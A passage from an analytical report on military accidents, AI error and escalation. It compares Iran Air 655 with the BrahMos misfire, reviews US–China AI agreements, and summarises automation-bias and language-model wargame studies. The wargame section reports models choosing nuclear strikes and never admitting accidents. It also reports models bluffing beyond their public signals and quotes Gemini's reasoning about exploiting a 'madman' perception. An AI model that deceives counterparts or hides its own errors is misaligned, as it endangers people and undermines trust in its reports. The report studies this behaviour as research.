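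Pakistan also had time to wait because a ceasefire along the disputed line in Kashmir had largely held for a year. If the same accidental BrahMos launch had happened in May 2025, when India was deliberately firing missiles at Pakistan, Pakistani officers would almost certainly have taken it for part of the attack.

### How a rival judges intent

| | Iran Air 655, 1988 | BrahMos, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
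| Kind of escalation risked | Inadvertent, because the captain ordered the shot | Accidental, because nobody in authority ordered the launch |
| Deaths | 290 | None |
| Relations at the time | American and Iranian forces were fighting that morning | Hostile, but with a ceasefire in place |
| Admission | Same day, with false details | After two days, with few details |
| Evidence the victim held | The flight's schedule and route | A radar track and wreckage |
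| The victim's response | Called it deliberate and went to court | Protested and demanded a joint inquiry |

The case that ended better had the slower admission, so speed alone cannot explain the difference. A quick statement may still be very useful when a rival is deciding within minutes whether to fire back. But if its details are false, it can do lasting harm, because each correction looks like another retreat from the original account.

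Existing hostility probably mattered more. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed that leaders read ambiguous information about a hostile state as confirmation of its hostility but give a friendly state the benefit of the doubt. Leaders also tend to think an adversary is more centralised and disciplined than it is, so they may assume that everything it does is policy, even when they know how often their own orders are not carried out as intended.

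Under the rule for combining reports, a government's starting belief can strongly affect what it concludes from the same evidence. As an invented example, suppose the evidence after a strike is ten times as likely if the strike was an accident as if it was deliberate. A government that initially saw a 10% chance of a deliberate attack would lower its estimate to about 1%, while one that started at 90% would still see a 47% chance.

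Deaths are a weaker guide to intent, since an accident can kill as many people as an attack. They mainly affect what leaders feel they must do. The BrahMos crossed airspace that airliners use, and the same accident could have hit one. Pakistan's government would then have faced a public demanding retaliation while India was still silent. Johnson points out that people can retaliate out of revenge even when they gain nothing from it. He acknowledges that his argument is mostly deductive, and two historical cases cannot separate the effect of deaths from that of hostility. Researchers have tried to study reactions to accidents more directly through experiments.

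### Why an AI failure may be harder to explain

A state that wants its rival to accept that an act was an accident has to establish up to three things: that nobody ordered it, why it happened, and that it will not happen again. AI makes some of these harder to establish than others.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that AI has nothing like the measurements used in nuclear arms control. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They measured the neutrons coming from the warheads, and experts on both sides could check the result against an objective standard. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate the workings of a neural network into concepts that people understand, but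 their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

This makes the cause hard to explain. If the software in the invented strait case had labelled the cargo plane hostile, the software's owner could publish the label and confidence score but might still be unable to say which features had caused the error. A rival would have little reason to accept a theory that the owner's own engineers disputed.

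The difficulty of explaining a model's behavior matters less when a state is trying to prove that nobody ordered an attack on civilians. Recordings of the crew, the text of their orders and the image on their screen can all support that claim. Human behavior is also hard to explain. The Navy's investigators had the Vincennes's data and could question the crew, but they could still only theorize about the role of stress and expectation.

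Software also has an advantage over people, because engineers can run it again. If they have kept the radar data and the exact version of the software, they may be able to reproduce the false label in front of foreign experts. NORAD's engineers could not do this with the faulty chip in 1980. But the demonstration would teach a rival how to fool the system, which few armed forces would accept while they still used it. Armed forces that replace their models often are also more likely to have failed to save the version they need.

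The hardest promise to support is that the failure will not recur. Testers can show that a corrected model handles the original case, but not that it will handle every similar one. A state could instead stop using the system and let the rival see that it had. This would be convincing because the state would be giving up a military capability, which a state at war would be reluctant to do.

These problems would be worse if several systems acted together. Kempkey and colleagues expect failures that arise among different AI systems and people to be hard to observe, attribute and stop. They call this the most speculative part of their argument, and add that AI-enabled monitoring could make some failures easier to see.

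### Blaming a machine as a way to back down

An unexplained failure might also help to end a crisis. Johnson raises this possibility while discussing the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that states can bargain by creating a risk that neither fully controls. If the danger comes from something outside both governments, such as a computer error, he suggests, the crisis becomes less of a contest of wills, and a leader loses less reputation by stepping back than by ignoring an attack.

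The BrahMos case gives this some support. India blamed a technical malfunction, which let Pakistan treat the launch as incompetence that called for a protest rather than a retaliatory strike. Pakistan could do this without believing every detail of India's explanation.

A state that attacked on purpose can also claim the strike was an accident, so the value of an explanation depends on how much more often a state would give it after a real accident than after a deliberate attack. To illustrate this with invented percentages, suppose a rival starts with a 50% belief that a strike was an accident, and consider each response separately.

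| The attacking state's response | How often after a real accident | How often after a deliberate attack | Rival's belief that it was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| It blames its AI | 100% | 80% | 56% |
| It opens its logs | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| It keeps its logs secret | 50% | 95% | 34% |

A state's explanation does little to change a rival's mind unless the rival can also see the system's logs, which make a large difference. A state that had a real accident but withholds its logs to protect secrets therefore looks guiltier than before. If rivals began to accept "the AI did it" routinely, more states would attack and then blame the AI, which would make the excuse less convincing.

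During the Cold War, the superpowers could often disown what their smaller allies did in regional wars, which helped them restrain those allies and avoid a direct clash. Kempkey and colleagues argue that autonomous systems and shorter deadlines erode this deniability. A rival that would have accepted that a militia had disobeyed orders may still regard a drone as an extension of the government that programmed it. Blaming a machine is therefore most likely to work when both governments already want to stop, since a rival that wants a war can reject the excuse without disproving it.

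### Rules for incidents at sea and for autonomous systems

Fujimoto and Benz contrast confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation, with arms control, which sets limits on weapons. They think it may be too early for arms control over AI, because private companies lead its development and the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

The best-known model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of collisions and near misses. Their ships and aircraft had to keep a safe distance, use agreed signals and avoid simulating attacks, for example by pointing guns at the other side. The two navies also had to exchange information about incidents and meet every year to review them, which let officers raise complaints before a quarrel reached political leaders.

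The agreement set no minimum distance in metres and did not limit either side's fleet. It also could not prevent deliberate acts, such as in February 1988, when Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. Because it bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, it did not apply between the United States and Iran when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner five months later.

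In a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It would set rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft so that an opponent does not mistake a programmed manoeuvre for a deliberate provocation. For instance, two navies could agree on how close an uncrewed boat may come to a warship and what signal it must give first.

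Such rules would avoid much of the problem that Fujimoto and Benz describe, because a captain can see whether a boat keeps its distance without knowing its code. The rules would be less useful for software that recommends targets, because outsiders cannot see its errors until somebody acts on them. No sea rule would have exposed the old database entry for Minab or the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo. Designers would also have to test every software update against the rules, and a rival would have to take the owner's word that they had done so.

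### Two promises of human control

American and Chinese leaders have twice agreed on a principle about AI and the use of force. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their commitment included no inspections, and it did not cover conventional weapons or the warning and intelligence systems surrounding the nuclear decision, which worry Shanahan.

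According to the American account, Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they agreed that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (SI, or superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government put the military point in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

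The difference in wording may reflect a difference in substance. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems and that Washington has not explained how much human involvement is enough. A commander might have to confirm each strike, or might only have to approve a whole operation once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments would also have to decide which actions count as major and how to monitor compliance.

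Even a strict promise of human control would have prevented few of the failures described so far, because people ordered the shots at the Tornado and Iran Air Flight 655 and approved the target in Minab. Such a promise matters most for weapons that could fire by themselves.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The newest instrument is an alert system meant to let governments warn each other of AI incidents. Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The talks did not cover American restrictions on chip exports. After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two statements, which are almost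 identical except that the American one uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

Nobody has published what the US-China channel requires. Bessent said in November that it would let either country promptly warn the other about serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

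Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* described some of what the planned channel still lacks. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said both countries' leaders should learn quickly of an incident that affected nuclear command systems.

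Most of these examples concern civilian AI, and economic officials run the talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session was part of the two countries' trade consultations. It is unclear whether the channel would cover a military error. Even if it did, the false report about the Chinese ship might not have qualified, because officials stopped the boarding before any harm occurred. To report it, they would also have had to reveal that they had been reading intelligence about the ship's cargo. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

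It is also uncertain whether the next session took place. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had promised one by November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as 27 November and said the two teams had been working on the agenda. On 24 November, a photo caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the session as due that month. There appears to have been no public confirmation by early December that the two sides met.

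India and Pakistan had a hotline in 2022, but reportedly nobody used it. A channel for military accidents would therefore need a rule requiring states to call by a deadline. The first message could be limited to what the sender knows, for instance that nobody ordered the launch and that the unit responsible has stopped firing. An explanation could follow once investigators had checked the records. This would give a rival information to act on within minutes, without repeating the mistake US officials made in 1988, when they described the airliner's flight path before examining the ship's own data.

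## Wargames and experiments on error and escalation

In an experiment, researchers can change one condition and compare the results, although the participants know that nobody will die. Researchers cannot do this with a real accident, such as by rerunning the BrahMos launch with the hotline in use or the Vincennes incident with a better display for the crew. Some experiments test whether people accept a machine's wrong answer, and others put language models in charge of imaginary countries.

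### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten pictures in which parts of the aircraft were hidden, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

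In most rounds, participants then received advice from a supposed teammate and could change their answer. The researchers varied the advice at random in three ways:

- It came from an AI algorithm or from a human analyst.
- The adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.
- The advice was right or wrong.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the likelihood of a change depended on how much they knew about the technology:

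| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as having read about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience, such as programming | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some background trust it too much, and people with a lot of background know when to question it. The right-hand column is the least certain, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

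People changed their answers three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Describing the adviser as well tested raised the rate by less than two points. People followed a well-tested human slightly more than a well-tested AI, but preferred the AI when neither adviser's testing was complete.

Good advice should change people's minds, so a changed answer does not by itself show automation bias. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer when an adviser, human or machine, disagrees.

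### West Point cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to perform differently from the military personnel who would do such a job. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with the 702 people in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

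| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, minus those who disagreed | −7 points | +27 points |

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to distorted judgement and trusted the software more appropriately. They think military education and exposure to AI probably helped, but say they cannot prove it.

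The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation. The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft, so they had better reason to keep their first answers. The basic comparison of how often the two groups changed their answers does not adjust for this skill. If skill explains most of the difference, armed forces should worry about operators losing practice at the task itself, as the experts Kunertova consulted did.

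The cadets' respect for testing is also hard to judge. It was sensible, because a record of extensive testing is useful information in real life. But the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random, so in the experiment the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other.

To measure automation bias more directly, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer against a guide. The civilians switched to a wrong answer in 9% of these 1,592 rounds. Since about half of the advice was wrong, they did so in roughly 18% of the rounds in which the AI made a mistake. This figure is the closest these experiments come to measuring a miss rate in the error-passing model. It is a low estimate because it leaves out people who had already made the same mistake before they saw the advice.

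Operators who use a system for months could do worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Ten rounds with an adviser that was right about half the time could not build that kind of trust. The cadets were also volunteers who received a small course bonus, and none thought a missile might be coming.

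The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't matter much because recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is reasonable for identifying the aircraft in the pictures, but less so for trust in AI, because many more people had used AI by 2025.

### The first simulations with language models

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a wargame with no human players that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. One language model played eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each country had its own history and goals, and chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no particular crisis.

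Rivera's group tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. All five escalated at first, even without a crisis, and none reduced the level of conflict over the course of a game. The escalation was sudden, and the researchers could not predict it. The most aggressive model was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.

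The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national-security experts and language models the same US–China crisis scenario. Later papers summarise the result differently. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, write only that the models' responses can be more aggressive. Both papers report that the models' choices depended on how the researchers framed the scenario.

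These studies are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models several times. But they raised the question of whether the models had a lasting tendency to escalate or were responding to how researchers had set up the game, and that question still matters.

### Less escalation from fifty extra words

Elbaum and Panter repeated the version of Rivera's game that starts without a crisis. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. They then tested changes that an ordinary user could make, running the game ten times for each change.

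One change was to the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word. The other changes added fewer than 50 words to about 1,800 words of instructions. Each country's score rose with the severity of its actions, from −2 for an action such as starting peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
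|---|---|---|
| None, with temperature at 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| A short summary of how conflicts escalate | About 5.9 | 8% |
| An instruction to weigh goals against unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature at 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature at 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| An instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

An instruction to think about avoiding escalation helped much more than information about escalation. The countries still became more hostile over the 14 days, but the score on the last day was about 40% lower with either that instruction or the lowest temperature.

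That instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks, but these were already rare. The original game produced an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per country, or about six across eight countries and ten runs, and they could all have occurred in one or two runs.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a user can make this model much less aggressive in this game, but they acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model told to look for peaceful options may recommend them as readily after a real invasion as after a false report of one. An officer who wants a bolder plan could also make the model more aggressive by adding 50 words to its instructions.

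A low temperature setting makes errors harder to catch because it makes a model's answers more alike. If the most likely answer is wrong, the model will repeat it more consistently, and a staff that asked the question several times could mistake the repetition for confirmation.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a longer game for newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War. One power had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

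In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The action did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 actions on an escalation ladder, adapted from one by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Payne gave each action a value, which the models could not see:

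| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight kinds of concession, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, deployments, tests and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes short of all-out war |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of an attack on cities |
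| 1,000 | All-out nuclear war |

The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to how much more forceful its action was. A lead of five points won the game.

At least one side made nuclear signals in every game. The next table shows the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level. A game that a model played against itself counts as two appearances.

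| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or more | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000 | None | 7% (one game) | 14% (two games) |

Payne reports that 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets. That figure may be too high because he counts everything from 450 upwards, including the threats at 850 and 950, which a model could make without having fired a nuclear weapon.

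The models never chose any of the eight concessions, even when they were losing badly. Their mildest action was to return to the starting positions, which they did in about 7% of their moves. After one side took an action at any nuclear level, its opponent's next action was less forceful in only a quarter of cases.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached level 450 on the escalation scale in 17% of its games and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may become dangerous as a deadline approaches.

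The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so those numbers are weaker evidence for an effect of deadlines than they appear. In one game, the instructions warned that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation" and that success required nuclear action, so a model that attacked may have been following its instructions. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

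The rules also favoured escalation. Players lost part of their armed forces in nuclear combat, but the rules gave no separate penalty for dead civilians, and a player that made concessions while its opponent advanced would lose ground. A human playing to win could also learn to escalate under these rules. The study is good evidence that these models will choose nuclear options when a game rewards them, but not of what they would recommend to a government that would face real consequences.

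### Accidents that no model admitted

Unusually, Payne's game included accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the game had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The chance depended on the model's assessment of the risk of miscalculation. The side that had the accident was told about it, but its opponent saw only the more violent action.

These risks accumulate quickly:

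*chance of at least one accident = 1 − (1 − chance per turn)^turns*

With a 10% chance of an accident each turn, a player that stays at a nuclear level has a 41% chance of at least one accident over five turns and a 65% chance over ten. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games.

Two accidents in the games produced all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a series of limited strikes in another, and the game escalated both to attacks on the enemy's capital and population. Some of the paper's footnotes describe one or both attacks as GPT-5.2's choices, but the main text repeatedly calls them accidents. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, doing so by the fourth turn of the game in which players had been warned not to hesitate.

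No model disclosed an accident to its opponent, although the game prompted the models to consider doing so and they could have used their public statements for it. Some tried to exploit the accidents instead. After one accident, Gemini wrote in its private reasoning that the opponent now thought it was more willing to take risks, and that it would "leverage this 'madman' perception to solidify my territorial gains". Such reasoning is part of the model's output and may not reveal what determined its choice.

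The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances. Jervis and Johnson describe similar mistakes by human leaders.

But the opponents often had good reason to suspect intent. When Claude took actions valued between 200 and 500, it went beyond its public signal 70% of the time. A few of those cases may have been accidents, but most were presumably deliberate. When a player regularly does more than it announces, another unexpected escalation looks deliberate too. A state that bluffs and deceives during a crisis would have the same trouble convincing others that a later accident was real.

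Because no player disclosed an accident, the games could not show whether an admission would have helped. Payne could test this by running new matches and having the game announce accidents automatically in half of them. In some of those, the opponent could also see proof of the accident, as it might if the logs were open. If opponents de-escalated only when they saw proof, that would support the idea that a bare claim of machine error does little to reduce escalation.

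Evidence about human reactions to automation is more limited. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest people may find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system would carry it out, because the leader has less power to call it off. If real leaders think the same way, automating a threat would make it more credible but also make a response to a false warning harder to stop.

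### The same question five times

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, published a test of eight models. These included GPT-5.2, newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne had used, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7. Experts in international relations wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, half of them about how far to escalate a crisis. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country concerned and adding sentences, then put each question to every model five times.

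In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers in which a model chose either nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

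This looks much calmer than Payne's tournament. Part of the difference is that a long game gives a model many chances to choose a nuclear strike. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which means some 32 choices between the two players. If each choice carried a 1.9% chance of nuclear use, at least one strike would occur in about 46% of games:

*1 − 0.981³² ≈ 0.46*

That is well below Payne's 95%, even allowing for the threats in his count. The calculation also treats the choices as unrelated, whereas in a real game each side reacts to the other. The growing hostility, the reward for escalation and the alarming scenarios probably explain the remaining gap. A low rate of nuclear answers to single questions is therefore weak evidence that a model would show restraint over a long crisis.

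The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions, and at least four did so for 67%. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time, so some of the variation may come from their order and some from chance.

An analyst who asked such a question only once would not see this variation. If the analyst asked five times, different answers would be a useful warning that the model's recommendation was not firm. Matching answers would be less informative, because five runs of one model on the same facts are not independent checks.

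The models' choices also varied with the country in the scenario. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In an earlier study that Elbaum and Panter describe, with 400 scenarios on broader foreign policy, models were most aggressive when they represented the United States or Britain. Some differences may be sensible, since countries have different forces and doctrines, but Jensen and colleagues say their design cannot show whether they are.

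Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers for three of the models. Together with the results from Elbaum and Panter, this shows that the wording of a request can push a model in either direction. A commander who receives only the recommendation cannot tell how much the wording affected it.

### From imaginary leaders to real staffs

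*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists the tasks for which governments and companies want AI, including mapping friendly and enemy forces, spotting unusual ship movements, choosing artillery targets, planning supplies and drafting possible courses of action. A model in one of these roles usually handles one part of a problem, and a person decides what to do with its output. None of the studies in this section proposes letting a language model run a country in a crisis.

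A staff can therefore be safer than the model it uses if an officer rejects an aggressive plan. It can also be less safe if the model gives it wrong facts, and tests of whether models choose peace are little guide to their accuracy. For example, a model with a perfect record in Payne's game could still have misread the cargo of the Chinese ship in CNN's account.

The studies cover only a few links of a cascade:

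| Study | Link that it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Whether an operator accepts advice about an aircraft | Real danger, long experience with the system and anyone further up the chain |
| Kahn and colleagues | The same link, with future officers | The same |
| Elbaum and Panter | How instructions and settings change a model's choice of action | Human readers and any measure of whether the action was wise |
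| Jensen and colleagues | How a model's recommendation varies with the question | Whether an official would follow it |
| Payne | How a rival responds to an accident, with models on both sides | Human leaders, allies and any admission of the accident |

None of these experiments tracks a false output from one person to the next, so they do not show how often a watch officer drops a confidence score when writing a report, or whether a commander would act differently if the report included it. They also do not include journalists or a public that wants its leaders to respond.

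Allies are missing from these experiments as well. In one of Payne's scenarios, imaginary allies watched the crisis but could not share intelligence, object to a strike or ask for proof. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding by a researcher named Touchent that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In a real alliance, two staffs could therefore give the same model the same facts in different languages and receive different advice. Each might then suspect the other of holding back intelligence.

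Researchers could test how errors pass through the early links of a command chain by having teams of three officers play an air-defence operator, a watch officer and a commander. Only the operator would see the radar picture and the software's label for each aircraft, which would be false in some rounds. Half of the teams would write their reports freely, while the other half would have to pass on the software's confidence score and say that the label came from software. The researchers could then count how often each group fired on a friendly aircraft and identify where in the chain the uncertainty was lost.

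Suppose that 40% of the teams writing freely fired in response to a false label and that the stricter reports cut this to 20%. The researchers would need about 80 teams in each group, or 480 officers, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Kahn and colleagues recruited half as many people at West Point. The researchers would also have to include real attacks, because a team that never fires would otherwise get a perfect score.
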